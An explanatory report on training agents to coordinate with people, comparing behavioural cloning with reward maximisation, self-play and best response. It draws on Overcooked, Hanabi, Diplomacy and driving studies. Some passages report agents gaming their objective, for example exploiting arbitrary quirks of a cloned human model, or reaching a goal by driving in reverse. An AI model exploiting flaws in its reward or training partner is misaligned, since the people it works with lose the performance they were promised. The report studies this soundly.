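# Imitation versus reward maximisation in agents that must coordinate with humans

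## What do imitation and reward maximisation each train an agent to do?

Human-AI coordination means building software agents that work well with people on tasks where the result depends on both, such as sharing a kitchen, playing a cooperative card game or merging into traffic. Researchers train such agents in two main ways. Imitation learning trains the agent to act as people did in records of the task. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to get as high a score, or reward, as it can. An agent trained by imitation learns the habits that people rely on in one another, along with their mistakes. An agent trained to maximise reward can find stronger strategies than people use, but a human partner may be unable to follow them.

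An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action until the task ends. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, such as points for a finished dish or minus one for a crash. A *partner* is any other person or program whose actions affect the reward. The value of an action may therefore depend on what the partner does. If two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, swerving left works when the other driver also swerves to their own left, but causes a crash when the other driver swerves right.

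### The two objectives

The simplest form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*. The training data are pairs, each made up of what a person saw (o) and what that person then did (a). Supervised learning fits a policy π to these pairs by making the following sum as small as possible:

L(π) = − Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

The term π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took in pair i. The logarithm makes the penalty small when this probability is high and large when it is close to zero. An action with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) uses this formula to train a policy to imitate human drivers.

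Given enough data, the policy with the lowest sum is the one that matches the frequencies of human behaviour. If 70 per cent of drivers give way at a certain junction and 30 per cent go first, the ideal clone gives way 70 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for outcomes, so a recorded blunder counts as much as an excellent move, and so does a habit that helps the score only because other people rely on it.

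Reinforcement learning maximises the *expected return*:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less than early ones. The E stands for an average over everything uncertain, including the shuffle of the cards, the partner's choices and the agent's own random choices. The algorithm lets the agent act, compares the returns, raises the probability of the actions that led to higher returns, and repeats. Training can run for a very large number of steps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies on 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

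This formula has no term for human behaviour, so it includes people's habits only if the designer writes them into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching a destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### Who is the partner during training?

When a task involves a partner, the return J(π₁, π₂) depends on both the agent's policy π₁ and the partner's policy π₂, so reward maximisation requires choosing a source for π₂ during training. Behavioural cloning does not require this choice because the agent interacts with no one while it learns. Its data already include the partners that the recorded people interacted with.

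In reinforcement learning, the agent most commonly trains with copies of itself in all the other roles, a method called *self-play*. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) writes the objective as a search for the pair of policies with the highest expected return, J(π₁, π₂), so training shapes both policies together. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites early work by Arthur Samuel on checkers (1959) and Gerald Tesauro on backgammon (1994). Self-play needs no human data, and the difficulty adjusts automatically because the agent's partner or opponent improves whenever the agent does.

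The alternative is to hold the partner's policy fixed and look for the *best response* to it, meaning the policy that earns the most against that particular partner:

BR(π₂) = the π₁ that maximises J(π₁, π₂)

A fixed partner does not learn, so its choices are part of the environment, and ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can find a best response to it. Several best responses may earn the same reward. People cannot play the huge number of games this training takes, so researchers use a *human proxy*, a model trained on human play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, cloned human players of a cooking game and trained a second agent to work with the clone in simulation. They got the best results by starting that agent in self-play and gradually moving it to play with the clone.

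A best response to a clone can behave differently from the clone. Suppose people tend to fetch a plate long before the soup is ready. A clone will also fetch plates too early, and two clones paired together will both wait with plates. A best response leaves the plate to its partner and brings the onion the soup still needs. Some later methods combine the two objectives by maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from a cloned policy.

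### Kinds of game, and what a convention is

How much the choice of training partner matters depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a *zero-sum game* the rewards add up to zero, so in a two-player game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *common-payoff game* all players receive the same reward. Most real-life interactions are *mixed-motive games*, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Cornelisse and colleagues class driving as a mixed-motive game because drivers have their own destinations but must all conform to the same norms and expectations.

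Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms converge to a minimax equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In this equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal against the worst the other side can do. In a balanced game, a player who follows such a policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not cover games that involve cooperation with people, because there may be very many ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them.

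Those ways of cooperating are conventions. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people can match up their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to either Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither cares which, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. If they dine every week and both keep going to Luigi's because each expects the other to be there, they have a convention.

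Lewis's definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if it meets these conditions, and if it is common knowledge in the group that it does:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
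- there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the existing one, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it, whereas eating and sleeping are regularities that have no such alternative. People following a convention don't all have to do the same thing. When a phone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait, and a rule that the original caller rings back would settle who does which.

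Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of the definition of a convention. Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention, such as sending thank-you notes after a dinner party, can still exist after people stop regularly following it. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as when a community believes its language is the only possible one. A looser definition is enough for studying trained agents. On this definition, a *convention* is one of several workable ways to solve a recurring coordination problem, and it holds because each party expects the others to follow it. The word "expects" needs some care when one party is a neural network. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses "convention" for the parts of a policy that depend on one another, and calls the term a convenient abstraction for learned policies,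 since its agents do not encode conventions explicitly.

### Three scores

An agent's result in a cooperative task depends on its partners, so the same agent has several scores. Its *self-play score* is what it gets when it plays with copies of itself. In this report, "solo performance" means the self-play score, since a two-player game can't be played alone. Its *cross-play score* is what it gets with partners it did not train with, which in most papers are agents from separate training runs. Its score with people is what it gets when it plays with human participants.

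Self-play and cross-play scores can differ widely in the restaurant game. If four agents are trained separately by self-play, and two always go to Luigi's while the other two always go to Fabio's, each scores 1 when paired with its own copy. When each is paired with the other three, only one pairing in three succeeds, so the average cross-play score is one third. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines these averages using a square table of the results of every pairing. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of all the other cells is the average cross-play score. If the two seats in a game differ, a pair's cross-play score is the average over both seatings. A large gap between the two averages is a sign that arbitrary conventions formed during training.

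Neither number is enough to tell how well the agent will coordinate with people. In the example, a person who prefers Fabio's would always meet half of the agents and never meet the other half. Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so many studies use a human proxy as the partner. Their results apply to people only to the extent that the proxy behaves like them.

In *zero-shot coordination*, an agent has to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter, with no joint training. Hu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for partners that independent designers also built to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Dizdarević and colleagues use "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may have learned in any way, as a person has.

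### The four test tasks

**Overcooked** is a common-payoff game for two cooks. Carroll and colleagues built the research version by simplifying a commercial video game. It takes place in a small grid kitchen that both players can see in full. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Players cannot send messages.

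Each soup earns 20 points, and the score is the total after 400 time steps. The players have to agree on who does which job and who steps aside, and the five kitchen layouts test different parts of this coordination. In Cramped Room, the players mostly get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, the clever plan is to pass onions across a counter rather than carry them round it. To get data for cloning, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout.

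**Hanabi** is a common-payoff card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, a player points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. This uses up one of eight shared tokens, which the team can regain by discarding or by finishing a stack. If someone plays a card that isn't next in its colour's stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

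The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but it drops to 0 if the team loses all three lives. Much of the early research instead counted the cards played before the third mistake, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Some shuffles make 25 impossible. The average was 23.37 among 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released from a site for keen players.

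Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs to play. Players therefore need conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. A hint about a single red card often means "play this now", though it names only the colour. In a finesse, a player gives a hint that seems to tell one partner to play a card too early. Another partner, whose turn comes sooner, sees the mistake coming, concludes that they must be holding the missing card, and plays it. The team then gets two cards played for one hint token, provided that everyone interprets the hint in the same way.

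**No-press Diplomacy** is a board game for seven players, set on a map of Europe, in which players cannot talk or write to one another. A player who controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Everybody sees the whole board, writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. Support is the main way to cooperate, and players have to work out from past moves alone who is helping whom.

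Many games end in a draw, and Bakhtin and colleagues then usually score each player by the square of their supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66, 23 and 11 per cent. An agent that is as good as its six opponents averages 1/7, or about 14.3 per cent, which is the baseline for Diplomacy results. The shares always add up to one, so the game is formally zero-sum. In practice, though, it is a game of mixed motives, because any two of the seven players can gain together at the expense of the rest, and winning without help is close to impossible.

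**The driving task** puts simulated cars into nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recorded by self-driving cars. Drivers have to agree on things like who goes first through a gap and how much distance to keep. Each car sees only part of the scene and has to reach the spot where its real counterpart ended up. In the 2024 version, Cornelisse and Vinitsky give a car a reward of 1 for getting within two metres of that spot and 0 otherwise. The car chooses one of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering every tenth of a second. The dataset does not include pedal or steering-wheel movements, so the researchers infer the human actions from the vehicles' positions and speeds. The 2026 version by Cornelisse and colleagues also subtracts 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

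Both studies report the percentage of cars that reach the goal, collide or leave the road. In their self-play tests, one policy drives every car. In human-replay tests, it drives a single car while the others repeat the paths that real vehicles took. The replayed cars cannot react, so they sometimes run into the test car from behind. The 2026 study therefore counts at-fault collisions, those that the test car caused, separately from all collisions.

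## Why can an agent excel with itself and fail with people?

Programs that learned by self-play, without human data, have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker. The same method often works badly when the person is a partner rather than an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can't hurt an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy, but in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can make both players lose the reward. There are also usually several good ways to cooperate, and an agent trained only to maximise reward has no reason to choose the one that people use.

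### Opponents and partners

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium policy averages exactly this value against the opponent's best reply and at least this value against any other reply.

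*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. If two laboratories find different equilibria, one player's policy from the first laboratory and the other player's policy from the second still form an equilibrium with the same payoff. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. Outside zero-sum games, neither the equilibrium nor the equal payoff is guaranteed.

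Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In both, the agent goes left or right, and then the person does. In the zero-sum game, the agent tries to maximise a number that the person tries to minimise. The agent plans for the person's best reply. Against that reply, the agent would get 3 by going right and less by going left, so it goes right. If the person then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

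In the common-payoff game, both players want a high number. The best outcome is 8, when the agent goes left and the person goes right. The agent goes left because it assumes the person will go right. If the person goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. If the agent knew that people made this mistake half the time, it would do better to choose a branch that always paid 5, since going left would be worth only 4.5 on average.

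The zero-sum guarantee applies to exact equilibria, but a trained agent only approximates one. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78 per cent over 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA still had serious weaknesses, as a program trained only to beat it won about 90 per cent of their games.

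The same method had a very different result in the seven-player game, where players need one another's support. A single DORA agent playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data, scored 11.0 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent baseline. A single SearchBot among six DORA agents scored 1.1 per cent, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random seed. A single agent from one run scored 7.5 per cent among six from the other, and 3.2 per cent when the runs were swapped. The researchers suggest that the two runs reached different equilibria. A support order in Diplomacy works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so an agent that backs a different, equally sensible attack contributes nothing.

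### Reward alone does not select a convention

In a common-payoff game, a joint policy with the highest possible reward is always an equilibrium, because all players share the same reward and no one can gain by changing their policy when it is already at its maximum. Some equilibria have low rewards, however, and several joint policies may tie for the highest. Garrido-Merchán calls the remaining problem equilibrium selection, as opposed to equilibrium computation. An agent may be able to find every good solution and still have no way to know which one its partner will use.

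Bakhtin and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that self-play doesn't guarantee good performance with human partners, even with infinite compute and memory. In their clearest example, agents that learned a cooperative game from scratch and could send each other free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English. Any code that carries the same information earns the same reward as English, so further training may improve the code without bringing it any closer to English.

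Even a toy task has many possible codes. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a game in which a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and all work equally well. Pairs that trained together did well, but agents from separate runs could not communicate. In another of the paper's tests, ten agents crossed a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right. Agents earned less when they were moved into a group with the opposite rule.

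Self-play can also settle on a convention that is worse for everyone. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with a version of the Stag Hunt, a standard game about the risk of relying on a partner. An agent gets 1 point for reaching a plant, and both agents get 5 if they reach the stag at the same moment. Early in training, a partner is rarely at the stag at the right time, so going there earns little and the agents learn to collect plants. The agents did not learn to hunt together in any of the ordinary self-play runs, so they cannot cooperate with a partner who does hunt.

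Hu and colleagues illustrate the selection problem with a game that has ten identical levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. They can do no better than pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average. If one lever is changed to pay only 0.9, it stands out, and two strangers who both pull it earn 0.9. If they both try for the full point instead, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Self-play agents do not choose the 0.9 lever, because two copies that train together can agree on one that pays 1. In the experiment, they earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while agents trained with Other-Play, the paper's method, chose the 0.9 lever.

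The features of a game do not always single out one solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) studies a two-stage version of the lever game in which several incompatible solutions are equally good under Other-Play, so it adds a tie-breaking rule. Larger networks can also make agreement harder. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs. As the networks grew more complex, different strategies emerged and cross-play scores fell.

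Hu and colleagues designed the lever game to exclude the shared associations that people use to coordinate. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark as a meeting place, although the payoff is no higher there than anywhere else. An agent that has to work with people needs to know these associations, and it cannot learn them from a reward that is the same for every meeting place.

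### An example with three choices

Suppose two players each pick A, B or C at the same time. Both earn 1.0 if they match on A or B, 0.9 if they match on C, and 0 otherwise. People pick C 80 per cent of the time, and A and B 10 per cent each. The table compares three agents.

| Agent | What it picks | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | always A | 1.0 | 0.10 |
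| Imitator | A 10%, B 10%, C 80% | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Best response to people | always C | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The self-play agent matches a person only when the person picks A, so it earns an average of 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10. The imitator and a person both pick C in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of rounds, which contributes 0.576. Matches on A and B add 0.02, for a total of about 0.60. The imitator scores the same with a copy of itself, because the copy picks each letter as often as people do. The best response is to always pick C, which matches a person 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

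The two columns rank the agents differently. The self-play agent comes first with a copy of itself and last with a person, so a designer who chose by self-play score would pick the worst partner for people. The imitator does much better with people because it has learned their preference for C. It still earns less than the best response because it also copies the 20 per cent of choices that go against that preference. More self-play would not help, because any run that reaches the highest self-play score ends on A or B, and both earn 0.10 with people.

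The self-play agent's score falls by 0.90 when a person replaces its copy. Even the best response scores only 0.72 with people, so no agent could avoid 0.28 of this loss. Of that 0.28, 0.10 arises because the human convention scores lower than A, and 0.18 because people don't follow it consistently. The agent loses the other 0.62 because it settled on the wrong convention.

Playing safe, as in a zero-sum game, gives a poor result here. An agent that picks A and B about 32 per cent of the time each and C about 36 per cent earns 0.32 with any partner, even one who is trying not to match. That is more than the self-play agent earns with people, but less than half of what the best response earns.

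### Three causes of a lower score

In a real task, the score may fall for three reasons when a person replaces a copy of the agent as its partner. The person and the agent may follow different conventions. The person may make errors that the agent's training did not allow for. Or the game may reach situations the agent never encountered in training, where its choices are unreliable whatever the partner does next. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies, and researchers have found ways to tell them apart.

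An agent can fail with people when it doesn't allow for their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in Overcooked where one soup is ready and another pot still needs onions. The person is in a better position to add an onion and the agent is in a better position to serve the soup, but the person is about to fetch a dish. An agent that assumes optimal play expects the person to add the onion, so it goes for a dish too, and nobody adds the onion.

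A researcher can estimate how much of the loss comes from such errors by training another agent directly against the partner used in the test. Carroll and colleagues did this with their human proxy and called the result a "gold standard". It scored lower than self-play agents scored with each other, because of the proxy's own limits. But the self-play agents did much worse than the gold standard when paired with the same proxy, so human error did not explain the whole loss. The comparison does not show whether the rest came from mismatched conventions or unfamiliar situations, since training with the test partner helps with both.

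**Unfamiliar situations** can make an agent fail with new partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this cause with a guessing game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. The other player, Bob, must guess the animal, and he can always work it out from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. The players need no convention, yet agents from ten separate self-play runs failed with one another because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

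Gessler and colleagues used Overcooked to test whether agents from different runs play badly together because they lack experience of the situations that arise. They recorded those situations and continued each agent's self-play training from them, but never trained agents from different runs together. If the cross-play score then recovers, a lack of experience was probably the cause. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank from 61 points to 8 in the Forced Coordination kitchen and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit.

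Training from more varied starting points helped less in the redesigned game, OvercookedV2, where the recipe changes and the cooks may have to signal it to each other. The gap stayed above 130 points in five of the six new kitchens. The self-play agents had invented arbitrary signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, and the varied starting points did not lead them to use the same ones.

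All of the partners in these tests were trained agents, so the results don't show that wider experience would solve the problem with people in the original Overcooked. The planning agent from Carroll and colleagues' earlier work offers some evidence that it wouldn't. This agent works out a nearly optimal joint plan from the current situation after every step, so it can handle unfamiliar situations, but its score still dropped sharply with the human proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from assuming that the partner would move optimally, when people are much slower. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

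When partners use different conventions, failures should cluster where one player has to interpret the other's action. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) finds this pattern in Hanabi, using a series of agents whose conventions are more elaborate at higher levels. When higher-level agents play a card just after a colour hint from a copy of themselves, the play fails about 1 per cent of the time. After a colour hint from a level-1 agent, the play fails 4.6 per cent of the time for level 2 and 13.3 per cent for level 5. A lack of skill would not explain the difference, because the same agents rarely fail after hints from their own copies.

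Another test would be to explain the agent's signals to the person. If the score then rose at once, with no change to the agent, mismatched conventions would be the likely cause of the earlier low score. The explanation would not stop an agent from freezing in an unfamiliar situation or a person from forgetting a card.

### When should the gap be small?

When a task has one obvious solution, separate training runs have little room to learn incompatible strategies. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues measured an average self-play score of 259 and a cross-play score of 257. In Asymmetric Advantages, both scores were 278. They think the scores are so close because these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. The gap between self-play and cross-play should also be small when players can do their jobs without relying on each other.

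Agents can behave quite differently and still coordinate without any loss in score. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk by different routes, and could exchange members and still get the same high score. But an agent that has always received onions from a partner on its right may not react properly when a person brings them from the left. Comparing the agents' actions would show a difference in both cases, so the better test is to swap partners and see whether the score falls.

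A small gap between trained agents does not prove that they will work well with people. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released online, including in Cramped Room. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it back down. A cross-play test cannot reveal this weakness if none of its agents ever leaves plates lying around.

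## What happened when the methods were compared with human partners?

In Overcooked, an agent trained to maximise reward alongside a model that imitated human players scored higher with real people than agents trained by self-play, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. In Hanabi, people scored about the same with a learned partner as with a hand-programmed one, but strongly preferred the hand-programmed one. Both studies were small, and later work has changed how far their results generalise.

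### The Overcooked experiment

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents that never meet people in training coordinate badly with them, and whether human data would help. They designed most of their five kitchens to make coordination difficult, so the differences they found are probably larger than in tasks where players can work independently. Besides Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they used two more. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve the soup. In Coordination Ring, the players walk round a loop between opposite corners and can collide if they go in opposite directions.

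The human data came from pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps, three times as long as the later test games. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and cloned a separate model from each. The training clone served as a partner during training, and the test proxy stood in for people in the simulated tests. Because the two models were separate, no agent could do well just by memorising its test partner. Still, both came from the same pool of players and the same cloning method. They acknowledge that the training clone was probably closer to the test proxy than to a real person.

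A neural network cannot learn from a raw map of the kitchen with so few games, so the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each state of readiness. The clones still got stuck sometimes, such as by walking into each other repeatedly, so a hand-written rule made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

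The experiment compared these agents:

- a self-play agent;
- agents from *population-based training*, in which three agents train in all possible pairings and a modified copy of the best one regularly replaces the worst;
- a planner that works out the best joint plan for both players, takes one step and then plans again;
- an imitator, which was the training clone itself;
- a best-response agent, trained by reinforcement learning with the training clone as its partner;
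- a second planner, which predicts the partner's moves from the training clone.

### Training a best response to a clone

In most kitchens, Carroll and colleagues could not train the best-response agent with the clone from the start. Because a competent clone can earn rewards alone, the agent often left it to do everything and never learned to cook.

The remedy was to begin with self-play, where nobody else can do the work, and then bring in the clone gradually. If the change starts at step t₀ and ends at step t₁, the share of self-play at a step t in between is:

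(t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₀)

In Cramped Room, the agent gradually shifted from training with itself to training only with the clone between 500,000 and 3 million steps, with an even split at 1.75 million. Forced Coordination did not need the self-play stage, because neither player can earn any reward there unless both learn to do their part.

Early in training, all the reinforcement learning agents received small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot. These rewards shrank to zero as training went on, so the final agents were maximising only the soup score.

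### Results with the test proxy

Each learned agent played 100 games of 400 steps with the test proxy in each kitchen, and the researchers repeated this for five training runs. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners of their own type, but struggled even to match the imitator when paired with the test proxy. Population-based training did not solve the problem, although it had seemed likely to produce more adaptable agents because each one meets partners other than itself.

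The imitator fell far short of the "gold standard", the agent trained directly with the test proxy. The best-response agent did better than the self-play and population-trained agents and came closer to the gold standard. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences between the training clone and the test proxy.

The researchers also watched the games and offered some tentative explanations. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it stood waiting for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The best-response agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually moved in one fixed direction for each part of the task. Human players had no fixed direction, so the two collided until the person gave way. The best-response agent took the shorter path when carrying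 a plate to the soup, even if its partner was in the way, but tended to adapt to its partner's route when carrying onions.

### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one of three agents: self-play, population-trained or best-response. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order. The best-response agent outperformed both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

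The researchers link the differences between kitchens to the quality of the clones and of the reinforcement learning:

| Kitchen | Human games kept | Typical clone, paired with itself | Best-response agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | like an average person | beat the self-play agent and human pairs |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | like an average person | the same from one seat; from the other, it left most of the hard work to its partner |
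| Coordination Ring | 16 | like an average person | beat the self-play agent and human pairs |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | much worse | less successful, because the clone was a poor model |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | much worse | less successful, because the clone was a poor model |

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when someone was standing in the corner it had to pass through. People learned to keep clear. The test proxy could not learn this, so the simulation made self-play look worse than it was with people. The training clone did not adapt either, so the best-response agent could not learn to make use of a partner who does.

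Part of the difference may be due to tuning. The researchers improved the training settings after the user study and re-ran the simulations, but did not repeat the tests with people, so the published simulations used better-tuned agents than the ones people played with.

The statistical result is also fragile. Many participants got in the agent's way instead of trying to cook, perhaps to see what would break it. The researchers removed 41 games, including these and some that were faulty. With the uncooperative games restored, the best-response agent still did significantly better than the population-trained agent, but its lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06). A conference reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that the error bars were clearly separate in only two kitchens. Another noted that playing the kitchens in a fixed order could produce learning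 effects. This is more of a problem for comparing kitchens than for comparing agents, since everyone followed the same order.

The study did not pair the imitator with people. Carroll and colleagues argue that it would have done worse than the best-response agent, because in some kitchens that agent and a person scored more than two people did together, and an imitator can rarely outperform the people it copies. This inference is reasonable, but the only direct evidence for preferring a best response over pure imitation comes from simulation.

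### When the human model is wrong

A best response is fitted to one particular partner, so it can fail badly if that partner is unlike the real one. The planner that used the training clone is the clearest example. Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two kitchens because the calculations were slow, and they made every player always choose its most probable action to keep the calculations manageable. The planner did well when it knew exactly how the test proxy would behave. When it relied on the training clone instead, the two players often fell into a loop of repeated moves. Because their choices had no randomness, the loop could last for the rest of the game and leave them with few points or none.

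Reinforcement learning has a subtler problem, which *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes as exploiting the biases of the human model. A cloned human model is reliable only in situations that resemble its training data. Elsewhere its actions are close to arbitrary, and some happen to be helpful. Over millions of training steps, an agent finds situations where the clone happens to help, earns extra reward in them and learns to bring them about. A real person acts differently in those situations, so the agent loses the extra reward.

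In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) give the example that such an agent might learn to hold back an onion until its teammate stands in a certain spot and faces a certain way, because that pause once led the training partner to do something useful. One remedy that Carroll and colleagues propose is to record people playing with the current agent, retrain the clone on those games and repeat. The clone would then have data on the situations the agent creates.

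Yang and colleagues also showed how much the 2019 result depended on the hand-built features. They wanted a clone that could play in any of about 10 trillion small kitchens, where no one could design suitable features by hand, so they gave it the full game state. The "human" data came from a simulated person whose behaviour they had partly fitted to real play. The clone delivered no soups in any of the five test kitchens. Its best response also did worse with the simulated person than an ordinary self-play agent did, reversing the 2019 ranking.

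The clone had failed even though its predictions looked good. Yang and colleagues found that it had achieved its low penalty under the behavioural cloning formula mostly by giving too much probability to waiting. The game runs fast, and people stand still in about 55 per cent of time steps, so a model can lower its penalty considerably without learning how to make soup. Suppose it ignores the kitchen and always gives waiting a probability of 0.55 and each of the other five actions 0.09. Its average penalty is about 1.41, compared with 1.79 for a model that treats all six actions as equally likely.

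To improve the clone, the researchers started with the network of a trained self-play agent and then adjusted it with the human data. The clone could already cook, so it only had to learn from the data how people differ from a near-perfect player. Best responses to these improved clones scored highest in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by a slim margin. All the tests used simulated people. In practice, a bad human model can be worse than none, at least in a game where people's main weakness is that they are slow.

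### Later work on the Overcooked result

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reused Carroll and colleagues' data and all five kitchens. They improved the clones by dropping the time steps in which both players stood still and by giving rarer actions more weight. They then trained a single best-response agent for all the kitchens, using the clones as partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), call this kind of training "behavioral cloning play" and propose an alternative that needs no human data.

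Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built agents with two levels. A manager chooses the next sub-task, such as fetching a dish, and a worker carries out the movements. The worker is rewarded only for finishing the sub-task, so relying on a teammate's odd habits does not increase its reward. In tests with people, the two-level agents scored at least 18 per cent more than the baselines, which included an ordinary agent trained as the best response to a clone. People also found the two-level agents more fluent, trustworthy and cooperative. One of these agents trained with the same clones as that baseline, so the training partner is not the only thing that determines how well an agent works with people.

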